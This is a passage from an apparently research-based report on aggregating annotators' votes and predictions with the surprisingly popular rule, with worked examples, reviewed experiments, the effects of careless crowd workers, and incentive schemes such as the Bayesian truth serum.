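Whether a platform should remove a headline depends on whether the headline is false and on what the platform should do about falsehoods. People who agree that a headline is false may still disagree about removing it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found that even when Republicans agreed that content was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to say it should be removed.

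Schoenebeck and Tao distinguish voters whose preference depends on a hidden fact from voters who want the same outcome regardless. Suppose 60% of annotators would keep a headline whether or not it is true, and the other 40% want to remove it only if it is false. If it is false, three-quarters of that 40% recognise this, so "remove" gets 30% of the votes. If it is true, a quarter of them wrongly think it is false, so "remove" gets 10%. Annotators who know these figures but aren't sure whether the headline is true will predict that "remove" gets between 10% and 30%. When the headline is false, "remove" therefore gets more votes than predicted and wins.

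Here the SP rule correctly detects a false headline, but it also chooses an action that 60% of the annotators would oppose even if they knew all the facts. Schoenebeck and Tao's own procedure is designed to find what most voters would want if they knew the facts, but it requires everyone to know how many voters have fixed preferences. They prove that without this knowledge, no procedure can both reliably find what the majority would want and give groups of voters no reason to lie.

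The people running a project rarely know how many of their annotators have fixed preferences. They can avoid the problem by asking annotators only whether the headline is false and leaving the removal decision to whoever sets the policy.

### The case for using the rule on contested labels

Prelec and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose the method for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit and for legal or historical disputes. They also point out that the SP rule doesn't need an outcome that someone can eventually verify, unlike prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on future events. This makes the rule attractive for annotation, where the correct label may never become known.

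A question may have a correct answer even if nobody can verify it. For example, a general either wrote a disputed letter or didn't, even if all the evidence has burned. Many legal disputes resemble guideline judgements and have correct answers where the law is clear. It is less clear that judgements of artistic merit have correct answers, because it is hard to say how the world would differ if the same painting had less merit.

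The 2017 art study doesn't settle the matter, because it scored the verdicts against market prices. Participants also gave each artwork a thumbs up or thumbs down and predicted how many art professionals and MIT students would give it a thumbs up, but the paper didn't use these responses. If the researchers had applied the SP rule to them, they would have had no correct answers to score the results against.

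Adding "given current evidence" to the question can help with forecasts, but it doesn't help here, because two people can study the same painting and still differ in taste.

A better argument for using the rule on offensive language is that a minority may understand words that others don't. An obscure slur looks harmless to most people, while an ordinary phrase in an unfamiliar dialect can look hostile. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Knowing what a phrase means to the people who use it is evidence in the theorem's sense. As in the Reno example, people who know an obscure slur can often predict that others will miss it.

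One alternative is to give more weight to the people a text is about. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) trained a model to predict which groups a text harms and how individual annotators would rate it. But members of the targeted group don't always give the harsher rating. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content targeting Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The SP rule has an advantage here because it can overturn a majority in either direction.

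These differences may come from attitudes as well as knowledge. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group have adopted for their own use, and argues that simply comparing insiders with outsiders misses the varied views within each group. Two people may both know a word's history and still disagree about whether a stranger should use it. The SP rule might recover what the word means in a given comment, but it could not determine which of their attitudes is correct.

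### Predicting how other groups will react

Some projects ask annotators about other people's reactions for purposes other than the SP rule. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), annotators predicted what their political opponents would find offensive. Although offence is a personal reaction, such a prediction has a correct answer, which a project can check by asking the opponents.

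For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. The answers about others differed less between groups. A woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher rating than a man when they rated harm to themselves, and 52% when they rated harm to others. For Black raters compared with White raters, the figure fell from 57% to 53%. This is mildly encouraging for the SP rule, because in the ideal model people with different evidence also make fairly similar predictions.

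But the raters also thought, on average, that others would find the images more harmful than they did. If annotators predicted vote shares this way, "harmful" would tend to get fewer votes than predicted, and the SP rule would favour "safe". We can't tell how large this effect would be, because Rastogi and colleagues asked about severity, not percentages. Some raters may also have taken "others" to mean the people an image was most likely to hurt.

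*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked people whether they agreed with a statement and whether most others would. The second answer is too coarse for the SP rule, since someone who expects 55% agreement and someone who expects 95% would both say yes. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) has a language model estimate, to the nearest tenth, what fraction of a broad pool of annotators would find a post offensive, and then whether a particular group would be more or less offended. The training rewarded only the final label, so it encouraged accurate estimates of the fraction at most indirectly.

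### Keeping the distribution of labels

For population facts and personal reactions, a project can keep all the labels instead of choosing one. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) describes datasets that treat the distribution of labels as the ground truth. The comment in the example would be labeled "40% offensive, 60% not offensive", and developers can train models directly on these percentages.

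A share describes only the people who were asked, so it matters who they were. *P1SCO* (2026) collected more than 28,000 labels of social interactions without combining them, and found that annotators' gender, age, nationality, political ideology and personality all helped predict their answers. It recommends reporting who the annotators were. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small, separate panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that the other panels rated as safe.

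The main drawback is the cost. Rastogi and colleagues collected at least 20 to 30 ratings per image and paid $22.50 for about 50 ratings. At that rate, 30 ratings of one image cost about $13.50, compared with $1.35 for three. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used only three annotators per item to label harmful election posts and took their majority vote as the ground truth. *Will Annotators Disagree?* tries to predict which items will divide people, which could let a project collect extra ratings only for those items.

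Keeping the distribution of labels also preserves mistakes. Röttger and colleagues point out that when a project invites personal views, it is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless answer. Even with the full distribution, a moderator still has to decide whether to keep or remove a comment.

A moderator can set a threshold that people can see and argue about, such as removing anything that offends more than a quarter of readers. The SP rule's threshold moves with annotators' predictions. Suppose two comments each offend 40% of readers, but annotators predict, on average, that the first will offend 30% and the second 50%. The rule calls the first offensive and the second inoffensive. That is reasonable if the predictions reveal how many people will misread each comment, but hard to defend in a dataset meant to record how people react.

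### A test before the project starts

A project can test its question on a pilot sample of perhaps 20 items that divide annotators.

1. *Write down what would show that a label is wrong, without mentioning how many people chose it.* It might be a clause in the guidelines, evidence of what a dialect word means, or the writer's own account. If the only possible evidence is a count of people, the label is a population fact, and the project should sample that population and keep the shares. If nobody can think of any evidence, the label is a personal reaction.

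2. *Ask two people who are responsible for the guidelines to label the items separately.* If they disagree after checking for slips, the guidelines don't settle the item, and annotators can't be expected to find an answer in them.

3. *Show annotators the reasons given on each side and let them vote again.* They should say what they learned, because some will change their vote only to be agreeable. Their new votes are no longer independent, so they shouldn't go into the final dataset.

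Suppose the comment from the example contains a phrase that 60% of annotators read as harmless. If most of them change their vote after learning that it is a coded insult, the minority had evidence they lacked, and the SP rule has a correct label to recover. If they already knew what the phrase meant and still don't mind it, the project should record that 40% of annotators object to it.

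## Asking annotators to predict the votes of others

Even when a project's question has a correct label, the project also needs to ask annotators to predict each other's votes. Prelec and colleagues suggested ways to ask, but wrote that they lacked the experimental evidence to recommend a particular one. Later experiments compared several formats, but for questions about rankings rather than labels.

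### Who "the others" are

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule compares a group's votes with predictions of those votes, so annotators have to predict the votes of that group. The 2017 studies worded the question in several ways. One version of the state-capitals survey asked about participants in the experiment, and another asked "What percentage of other people do you think thought (a) was true". Dermatologists predicted the opinions of other dermatologists. In the art studies, everyone made separate predictions about art professionals and MIT students, but McCoy and Prelec used only the prediction about the person's own group.

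Asking annotators to predict the votes of "other people" is risky because they could take it to mean the general public. Suppose 30% of trained annotators misread a clause and wrongly call a comment a violation. Annotators might predict that 35% of their colleagues will call it a violation, but only 10% of the public. If they have the public in mind, the vote for "violation" exceeds its predicted share by 20 points and the rule selects the wrong label. A safer question would be "Out of 100 other annotators trained on these guidelines, how many will call this comment a violation?" Prelec and colleagues also suggest telling people who else is in the sample.

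Whether annotators include their own votes in their predictions matters less. In a group of five, a person's own vote is a fifth of the total, so if everyone includes it, the gap between actual and predicted shares shrinks by only a fifth and the same label wins.

### Percentages, scales and rankings

With two labels, annotators need to predict the percentage for only one, because the other label gets the remainder. The dermatologists instead chose one of eleven points, from everyone calling the lesion benign to everyone calling it malignant, and the researchers converted their choices to percentages. A scale like this is too coarse near its ends. Annotators who expect 4% of others to disagree must choose 0% or 10%, and if everyone in the majority chooses 0%, a single dissenting vote can make its label win.

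Percentages become impractical when there are many possible answers. Four items can be ranked in 24 different orders, and nobody can sensibly estimate the popularity of each. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, therefore asked for predictions without numbers. They compared six formats, shown here for a question about the populations of four countries:

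| Format | Vote | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-None | The most populous country | None |
| Top-Top | The most populous country | The most common answer |
| Top-Rank | The most populous country | All four countries, from most to least common answer |
| Rank-None | All four in order of population | None |
| Rank-Top | All four in order of population | The country that most often comes first |
| Rank-Rank | All four in order of population | The most common order |

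Workers voted in Part A, and the prediction questions began "Imagine that other participants will also answer Part A". In the Top-Rank format, workers then predicted how the countries would be "ordered from the most common response (top) to the least common (bottom)".

### The 2021 ranking experiment

Hosseini and colleagues recruited 720 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wrote 60 questions, 20 each about country populations, film box-office earnings and painting auction prices. Each question had four options, spaced six places apart in the true ranking. They collected 20 responses per question in each format, for a total of 7,200.

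Each worker answered five questions in one format and five in another. A tutorial before each set described someone's beliefs about the correct answer and about other people's answers. Workers had to enter the vote and prediction that matched those beliefs before they could continue. They were paid 50 cents, plus another 50 cents if they could recall their last vote, which over 82% did. They received nothing extra for accurate predictions. The survey took about 15 minutes on average, so workers earned at most about $4 an hour.

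The workers' votes for the top option out of four were wrong about 75% of the time, as random picks would be, and so were their predictions of the most common answer. In the full rankings, both votes and predictions got about three of the six pairs wrong, which is the average for a random order. Combining votes with predictions gave significantly lower errors on both tasks.

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule uses the difference between the two camps' predictions, so neither camp has to predict accurately. Suppose that half the annotators vote for the correct one of two labels, which is no better than chance. They expect 60% of others to disagree with them, while the other half expect only 30% to disagree. The SP rule multiplies each label's share of the votes by the disagreement its voters expect, and it picks the correct label because 50 × 60 is more than 50 × 30.

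Any sensible way of combining votes may beat the average individual, so comparing the SP method with other voting rules is more informative. Hosseini and colleagues compared it with six rules that ignore predictions. With Rank-Rank responses, the SP method beat all six, even though those rules were given three times as many votes. It recovered the full ranking best in each of the three subjects, but it identified the top option better than all six rules only for countries and films.

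Asking for more detailed predictions also helped more than asking for more detailed votes. Top-Rank did significantly better than Rank-Top, although workers took about as long on both and found them similarly difficult. A project that can ask only one detailed question should therefore probably use it for the prediction.

### Turning a ranking into percentages

The SP rule needs percentages, so the 2021 method has to supply them. It takes two options at a time and looks at which one each worker expects to do better. It then fills in a number using two parameters, α (between 0.5 and 1) and β (between 0 and 0.5):

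- If a worker voted for the first option, their predicted share for it is α if they expect it to lead and 1 − α if they don't.
- If they voted for the second option, their predicted share for the first is 1 − β if they expect the first to lead and β if they don't.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, for example, a worker who expects the first option to lead counts as predicting that it will get 70% of the votes. If all the workers expect it to lead, it needs more than 70% of the votes to win.

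When a worker predicts only the most common answer, that answer appears in just three of the six pairs, and the method enters 50% for the other three. These uninformative predictions pull the result towards the majority, which may be why Rank-Top did worse than Top-Rank.

Hosseini and colleagues chose the parameters by trying a grid of values on 15 questions per format and keeping those with the lowest error. This required known answers, so the method could no longer be used on a single question without calibration data. They set aside the other 45 questions for testing, but according to a footnote, the SP errors are averages over all 60. If so, the results include the questions used for fitting and may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is.

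In a follow-up, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) found that any values within the allowed ranges would work, and used α = 0.55 and β = 0.1. With these values, a worker who voted for the first option and expects it to lead counts as predicting 55% agreement, while one who voted for the second and expects that to lead counts as predicting 90%. The result can therefore depend on which option is listed first. Choosing α and β so that they add up to 1 avoids this.

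For two labels, asking for a percentage is simpler and preserves more information. In the Reno example, everyone would name "not west" as the most common answer. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, "west" would then need more than 30% of the votes to win, so it would lose with exactly 30%. With the original percentages, it only has to exceed 10.5%.

### Partial rankings and sample sizes

In the 2024 follow-up, 432 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about 36 items in each of the same three subjects, five items at a time. In one new format, workers picked the top two items and predicted the two that other workers would pick. The researchers applied the SP rule within each group of five and merged the results into a ranking of all 36. Picking two items recovered the true ranking about as well as ordering all five, and the difference was not statistically significant. Annotators may therefore not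 need to rank a long list of labels.

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) pooled the responses from the two experiments and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the Rank-Rank format with four options, the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, scored 0.13 from votes alone and 0.54 when SP used the predictions first. The Maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst head-to-head result, rose from 0.40 to 0.62. The benefit of predictions looks much smaller with a better voting rule. These figures don't replicate the earlier results, because they come from the same workers. The researchers also used the true rankings to keep the options well apart, which a project without known answers cannot do.

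*Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) gives an upper bound on how many votes and predictions the method needs. The bound grows with the number of possible orders, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. The work on partial rankings suggests that the number needed to find only the best option grows in proportion to the number of options. Both results are only rates of growth, so a project can't use them to calculate how many annotators to hire.

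The bounds also assume a favourable crowd. The models contain experts and non-experts, and the noisier the non-experts are, the more experts the method needs. But even the non-experts are more likely to give the correct order than any other single order. Their mistakes are scattered, so the bounds don't cover the case for which the SP rule was designed, where many people make the same mistake, such as believing that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

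### Whether every annotator must predict

In the ideal model one prediction is enough, but real predictions vary. Suppose that 20 annotators vote on an item, that they come from a population in which 30% favour a certain label, and that individual predictions typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points. If all 20 predict, chance variation in the gap between actual and predicted vote shares is about 11 points. If only 10 predict, it is about 12, and with five it is about 14. Most of this variation comes from the votes, so a project can ask a random half of its annotators for predictions and spend the money saved on more votes.

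The choice must be random because the two camps predict differently. Volunteers, or the fastest workers, might come mostly from one camp.

Asking for predictions only when the first few annotators disagree is riskier. If 30% of annotators know the correct label, the first three will all miss it 34% of the time. The project would then not ask for predictions on those items, even though an expert minority could have corrected the label. With seven annotators, the figure falls to 8%.

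### The false consensus effect and other errors

The classic evidence that people expect others to agree with them (the false consensus effect) comes from three studies of 504 Stanford undergraduates by Ross and colleagues (1977). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises these studies. In one, 320 students read a hypothetical story, said what they would do and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. In another, 104 students answered similar questions about wearing a sandwich board. Both studies found a strong effect.

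Even ideal voters in the two camps predict different vote shares. The gap between their predictions equals the difference between the vote shares in the two worlds, multiplied by the difference in how likely the camps think one of those worlds is. For Philadelphia, that is 6/21 × 1/2, or about 14 points. In the 2017 studies, the gap ranged from 14 points for the general-knowledge questions to 45 for the skin lesions. We can't say how much of this exceeded the gap between ideal voters without knowing how people would have voted in the other world.

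The break-even condition shows when an excess would matter. In the Reno example, "west" has 30% of the votes, and the table shows how many it would need under different errors:

| Error in the predictions | "West" voters predict for "west" | "Not west" voters predict for "west" | Votes "west" needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original example) | 15% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Both camps expect 40% less disagreement than before | 49% | 6% | 10.5% |
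| Both camps expect 5 points less disagreement | 20% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Only "west" voters overestimate agreement | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Both camps overestimate "west" by 20 points | 35% | 30% | 31.6% |

If both camps underestimate disagreement by the same proportion, the false consensus effect cancels out. If they underestimate it by the same number of percentage points, the threshold moves further from 50%. This shift helps "west" here, but it would help a misinformed minority just as much.

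The most damaging error in the table occurs when both camps overestimate the same label's share of the votes. This could happen with any rare label, because people tend to overestimate small shares.

It can also do harm if only the correct voters predict badly, and the survey's design might encourage this. Someone who is certain that Harrisburg is the capital should still predict that few others know this, but people can easily confuse their confidence in an answer with its popularity. Among the dermatologists, the correlation between the predicted vote for "malignant" and the person's own probability of malignancy was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. Some of that may be reasonable, since a doctor who sees an obvious tumour should be confident and expect others to agree. Prelec and colleagues suggest, as speculations for future testing, not asking for confidence before the prediction and encouraging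 people to consider whether they are in the minority.

Predictions near 50% are common even among motivated people. The share of individual predictions between 40% and 60% was 36% in the state-capital studies, 56% in the Mechanical Turk study and 19% among art professionals. Some of these answers are honest forecasts of a close vote. An annotator who gives the same prediction for every item is easier to spot, and Prelec and colleagues suggest asking such people whether that prediction reflects what they believe.

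### The cost in time and effort

There are few published timings. In the 2017 general-knowledge study, workers took an average of 17 seconds to vote, state their confidence and make a prediction. The 15 minutes in the 2021 experiment included two tutorials, two reviews and a quiz as well as the ten questions. Workers in that experiment took significantly longer when the predictions were more detailed, but did not rate those formats as noticeably harder. In the 2024 follow-up, the only format that took significantly longer was one in which workers picked three items and predicted a full ranking.

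If each part of the 17-second question took equally long, a prediction would add about six seconds. For 1,000 items with ten annotators each, that is roughly 16 hours of work. Adding a prediction would double the time spent on a quick trivia question, but add little to a task that starts with reading a long conversation.

The money spent on collecting predictions could instead buy more votes. Extra votes make the majority less accurate only on misleading items, so predictions are worth paying for mainly if a project expects many such items.

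## Using paid crowd workers

Paying for predictions is worthwhile only if annotators make them with some care. Many annotators are crowd workers who earn a fixed amount per task, so spending time on a prediction lowers their hourly pay. The 2017 paper included one study of such workers, which had a modest result.

### The trivia study on Mechanical Turk

Prelec and colleagues paid 39 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $5 to judge 80 general-knowledge statements, such as "The Iron Age comes after the Bronze Age". For each statement, workers voted true or false, rated their confidence and predicted the percentage of people who would vote "true". They averaged 17 seconds per statement, or about 23 minutes for the whole survey, so they earned roughly $13 an hour. The instructions were not to look up the answers. Workers who took longer were no more accurate, which suggests that few looked them up.

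The surprisingly popular (SP) rule made 14% fewer errors than a majority vote, with a reported p-value of 0.031 from a sign test. This test counts only the statements that one method got right and the other got wrong. The p-value is consistent with six such statements, all of which the SP rule got right (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 0.031). If those six are 14% of the majority vote's errors, the majority vote was wrong on about 43 of the 80 statements and the SP rule on about 37.

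The rule had little room to do more, because the average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the statements. Suppose that a share *s* of workers predict 50% for a label and the rest predict *q* on average. The label then needs more than

*s* × 50% + (1 − *s*) × *q*

of the votes to win. As *s* grows, this threshold approaches 50%, and if everyone predicts 50%, the SP rule is the same as a majority vote. With average predictions between 40% and 60%, the rule can never overturn a majority larger than 60%.

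### Other differences between the studies

It would be easy to blame the flat fee, but the other studies don't support that very well:

| Study | Respondents | Payment | Individual predictions near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first version | 51 MIT business students | Feedback only | 36% (average of the three versions) |
| State capitals, second version | 32 Princeton students | $15, plus $15 bonuses for the two best sets of answers and of predictions | as above |
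| State capitals, third version | 33 members of the MIT community | $15, plus $25 bonuses for the top 20% in answers and in predictions | as above |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | $5 | 56% |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | A charity donation and a $1,000 prize draw | 30% |
| Art prices | 20 MIT students | $20 | 29% |
| Art prices | 20 art professionals | None reported | 19% |

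Only two of these studies paid for accurate predictions. The art professionals had no such incentive and gave the fewest predictions near 50%. They were also judging things they deal with at work, and researchers visited them in their offices.

The choice of questions probably mattered too, because the researchers balanced them in a way that ordinary datasets are not. In pilot surveys, they measured how many people got each statement right, then paired a statement that 30% got right with one that 70% got right. They also balanced true and false statements. As a result, when most pilot respondents voted "true", the statement was true exactly half the time, so the majority's answer carried no information about the truth.

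The state-capital questions each named the state's most populous city, so anyone who noticed the common mistake in one question could predict it in the next. The trivia questions covered history, language, science and geography, and each involved a different misconception.

Chance could also account for some of the gap. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 30 ideal respondents and 50 questions, and the SP rule's advantage over a majority vote was statistically significant in only about 40% of them. And crowd workers can make useful predictions without a bonus for accuracy, as they did in the ranking experiment by Hosseini and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from the trivia study how much of its weak result came from using paid workers.

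### Three kinds of careless worker

The effect of carelessness depends on what careless workers do. In the Reno example, 30% of annotators correctly vote "west" and the average prediction for "west" is 11.5%, so "west" wins because its vote is 18.5 points higher than predicted. The table shows what happens if 40% of workers are careless in one of three ways.

| What careless workers do | Votes for "west" | Average prediction for "west" | Careless share at which the rule fails |
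|---|---|---|---|
| Vote sincerely but always predict 50% | 30% | 26.9% | Above 48% |
| Vote and predict at random | 38% | 26.9% | Never |
| Always click "not west" and predict 50% | 18% | 26.9% | Above 27% |

In the first row, careless predictions raise the threshold while the votes stay the same. If *c* is the share of predictions that are careless, the rule fails when 0.5*c* + 0.115(1 − *c*) is above 0.30, or when *c* is above about 48%.

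Workers who answer everything at random pull both sides of the comparison toward 50%. If they make up a share *c* of the crowd, the margin shrinks to 18.5 × (1 − *c*) points but stays positive. In a small crowd, chance can reverse a small margin. With 80% random workers, the margin would be only 3.7 points, far less than the normal variation among 20 votes.

The third kind of worker is the most harmful because they take votes from the correct label and also raise its threshold. They could be people who always click the first option or leave a preselected one. The share of votes for "west" is 0.30(1 − *c*), which falls below the average prediction once *c* passes about 27%.

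Such workers can also make the SP rule choose the wrong label on easy items. Suppose that 95% of careful workers choose the correct label and that they predict, on average, that 90% will. A majority vote would still select the correct label even if 40% of all workers clicked the wrong one by default. But if 10% do so and predict a 50/50 split, the wrong label gets 14.5% of the votes against an average prediction of 14%, and the SP rule selects it. In this example, the rule fails once such workers exceed about 9% of the total. This is worrying because most datasets contain far more easy items than misleading ones.

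A project can remove much of this danger by showing the labels in a random order for each worker, with none preselected. Workers who always click the first option will then in effect be voting at random, as in the second kind of carelessness.

### Flat fees, accuracy bonuses and agreement bonuses

A worker who is paid a flat fee and cares only about money has no reason to think about either question. Many people answer honestly anyway, but a project may want to reward careful answers.

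Votes and predictions should be paid for differently. To pay for correct votes, a project needs gold questions, which are items whose correct label it already knows. It can mix a few of them in with the rest so that workers can't tell which answers will be checked. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, and concluded that comparing answers with the truth is better whenever the truth is available. Even a small chance of a check preserves the incentive to answer honestly, provided that the scoring rule rewards honesty.

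Workers' predictions can be scored without gold questions by comparing them with the actual votes. A simple bonus might pay 10 cents per item, minus 10 cents times the squared error. If 95% of workers choose the correct label, someone who predicted 90% would earn 9.98 cents, and someone who predicted 50% would earn 7.98 cents.

On a misleading item, however, this bonus may not reward careful thought. In the Reno example, the majority predicts 10% for "west" and the actual share is 30%, an error of 20 points. A worker who enters 50% without thinking is also off by 20 points and earns the same 9.6 cents. The incentive to predict carefully comes from the easier items, so it makes sense to base the bonus on a worker's average score over a batch.

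Giving prizes to only the best few predictors, as in two of the state-capital studies, can encourage workers to gamble on unusual predictions, because predictions that resemble everyone else's are unlikely to win.

Paying workers to agree with each other is the simplest scheme and the worst for the SP rule. Lehmann traces it to an image-labelling game from 2004, in which two players earned points if their descriptions matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. In the Reno example, a worker who knows the answer expects 15% of others to say "west". With a 10-cent bonus for matching another worker, the true answer earns an average of 1.5 cents and the common mistake 8.5 cents. If more than about 62% of the expert minority switch their votes to get the bonus, the share of votes for "west" falls below the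 average prediction and the rule fails. Rejecting work that disagrees with the majority creates the same incentive.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum was designed to reward honest votes without gold questions. Each worker's score has two parts. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give it in this form:

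score = ln(*x*ⱼ / *g*ⱼ) + α × Σₖ *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

Here *j* is the label the worker voted for, *x*ₖ is the actual vote share of label *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share the worker predicted for it. *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for label *k*. The first part, the information score, is positive if the worker's label is more common than predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The constant α sets the weight of the predictions and must be above zero. With α = 1, the workers' scores add up to zero.

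In the Reno example, suppose that everyone predicts their own camp's average. The geometric mean of the predictions is 11.3% for "west" and 88.5% for "not west", which gives these scores with α = 1:

| | "West" voters | "Not west" voters |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.30/0.113) = 0.977 | ln(0.70/0.885) = −0.234 |
| Prediction score | −0.072 | −0.154 |
| Total | 0.905 | −0.388 |

At 20 cents a point, each "west" voter would gain about 18 cents on top of the base pay and each "not west" voter would lose about 8. With 30 "west" voters and 70 "not west" voters, the gains and losses cancel out.

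If a single worker predicts 0% for a label, the score is undefined because it uses the logarithm of the predictions' geometric mean, which is then zero. A project would have to limit predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

#### Why honesty pays, and when

Workers don't know the final vote when they answer, so what matters is the score they expect. The Philadelphia model shows how this works. Someone with a "no" signal believes there is a 5/6 chance that the "no" world is the actual one. If everyone else is honest, voting "no" earns an information score of 0.616 in that world and −1.132 in the other, for an expected score of

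5/6 × 0.616 + 1/6 × (−1.132) = 0.32.

Someone with a "no" signal would earn an expected −0.14 by voting "yes". Someone with a "yes" signal would earn an expected 0.01 by voting "yes" and −0.55 by voting "no". Both types do better by voting honestly, including the one who expects to be in the minority.

This requires everyone else to be honest, workers to share a common prior, and workers with the same evidence to draw the same conclusions from it. The crowd must also be large, because in a crowd of five, each worker raises a label's vote share by 20 points by voting for it. Lehmann describes later versions that work with three or more people but are more complicated.

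Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. Suppose every worker clicks the first label and predicts that 100% of the others will do the same. All the scores are zero, which is also the average score when everyone is honest and α = 1. The workers therefore earn as much on average as they would by being honest, without reading anything.

The prediction score has the same weakness as the squared-error bonus. In the Reno example, someone who enters 50% scores −0.082, which is better than the −0.154 of a "not west" voter who predicted sincerely.

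### Experiments that paid people by the truth serum

Few workers could follow the formula, so most researchers don't show it to them and say only that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that most experiments on the truth serum really test whether people believe the claim. The claim may also be false, since honesty pays best only under the conditions above. Lehmann notes that in at least one study, honest answers did not maximise people's expected rewards.

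Frank and colleagues ran the largest tests, on Mechanical Turk. In one, workers flipped a coin five times and earned one cent for each "heads" they reported. One group of 1,822 workers read that researchers had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling and information" and that workers with scores in the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. The other 2,032 workers received neither the message nor the bonus offer. "Tails" made up 43% of reports without the message and 47% with it, while honest reports would be expected to give 50%.

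More than half of the apparent cheating disappeared. But a worker could gain at most five cents by lying, while a chance at the 50-cent bonus was worth about 17 cents on average. Workers given the truth serum were also offered more money, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to the truth serum itself. In a second test, with dice, both truth-serum groups reported more honestly than the group without it. Showing workers their scores as they answered did not significantly change the rolls they reported.

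Reporting a coin flip takes no knowledge or effort, so coin-flip experiments are weak evidence about labelling. In a 2011 experiment closer to labelling, Shaw and colleagues asked laypeople to judge the quality of content. According to Lehmann, they found that the intimidation method produced more accurate reports than a standard bonus for accuracy. In several experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. In one experiment, people were shown only their scores after each answer, with no assurance that honesty would pay. Their answers still became more accurate as the survey went on, which is some of the best evidence that the scoring itself works.

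The truth serum may do little to stop workers from clicking a default. When Baillon and colleagues (2022) gave some survey respondents a preselected answer, the respondents chose it more often than they otherwise would have, and the truth serum reduced this tendency only slightly. Randomising the order of the labels is cheaper and probably works better.

Tests on personal opinions have been less encouraging. Two of them were registered reports, studies whose plans a journal reviews before the researchers collect any data. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), by Schoenegger and Verheyen, found no significant difference between answers given under the truth serum and those given without an incentive, and reported this as a failure to replicate an earlier positive result. *Does Truth Pay?* (2025) randomly assigned 877 people to a regular incentive or to one of two versions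 of the truth serum. The researchers expected the truth serum to make people more willing to admit to socially undesirable views, but those who received it agreed with such views less often.

These studies asked about attitudes, which people may misreport to look good. An annotator deciding whether a comment breaks a guideline has less reason to hide an opinion and more reason to save time. The registered reports are therefore stronger evidence against using the truth serum for subjective labels than against using it for factual ones.

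The 2022 report also found weak evidence that asking for predictions changes people's own answers. A project can reduce this risk by making workers submit their vote before they see the prediction question, although they will soon learn to expect it.

Researchers still use the method. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) offered a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest scores on a simplified truth serum. Lehmann thinks the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these schemes for practical use. For most annotation projects, a fair flat fee, with gold questions for the votes and a small accuracy bonus for the predictions, seems a better choice because workers can understand it and the project can describe it truthfully.

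More elaborate payments can make answers worse. Lehmann describes a 2014 Mechanical Turk experiment by Gao and colleagues on peer prediction, a related scheme that pays workers according to how their reports compare with others' reports. Workers played the game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. Labelling usually gives workers fewer chances to learn to coordinate, but unlike this game, it also requires effort.

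### Workers who want a particular label to win

These payments will do little to deter dishonesty in a worker who cares which label is chosen. Someone who wants political posts from one side removed may be willing to lose a few cents on a dishonest prediction.

Schoenebeck and Tao designed a mechanism for voters with a stake in the outcome that uses no payments. Adapted to a comment that a platform might remove, their questionnaire would offer four answers:

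- (a) I want it removed, whatever others know about it.
- (b) I want it kept, whatever others know about it.
- (c) Having read it, I am more inclined to remove it than before.
- (d) Having read it, I am less inclined to remove it than before.

Only people who choose (c) or (d) predict what percentage of all voters will choose (a) or (c). The mechanism counts each (a) as a vote for removal and assigns it a prediction of 0%, and counts each (b) as a vote against and assigns it a prediction of 100%. If more than half of voters choose (a), or more than half choose (b), that side wins. Otherwise, the comment is removed if the combined share of (a) and (c) is above the median prediction.

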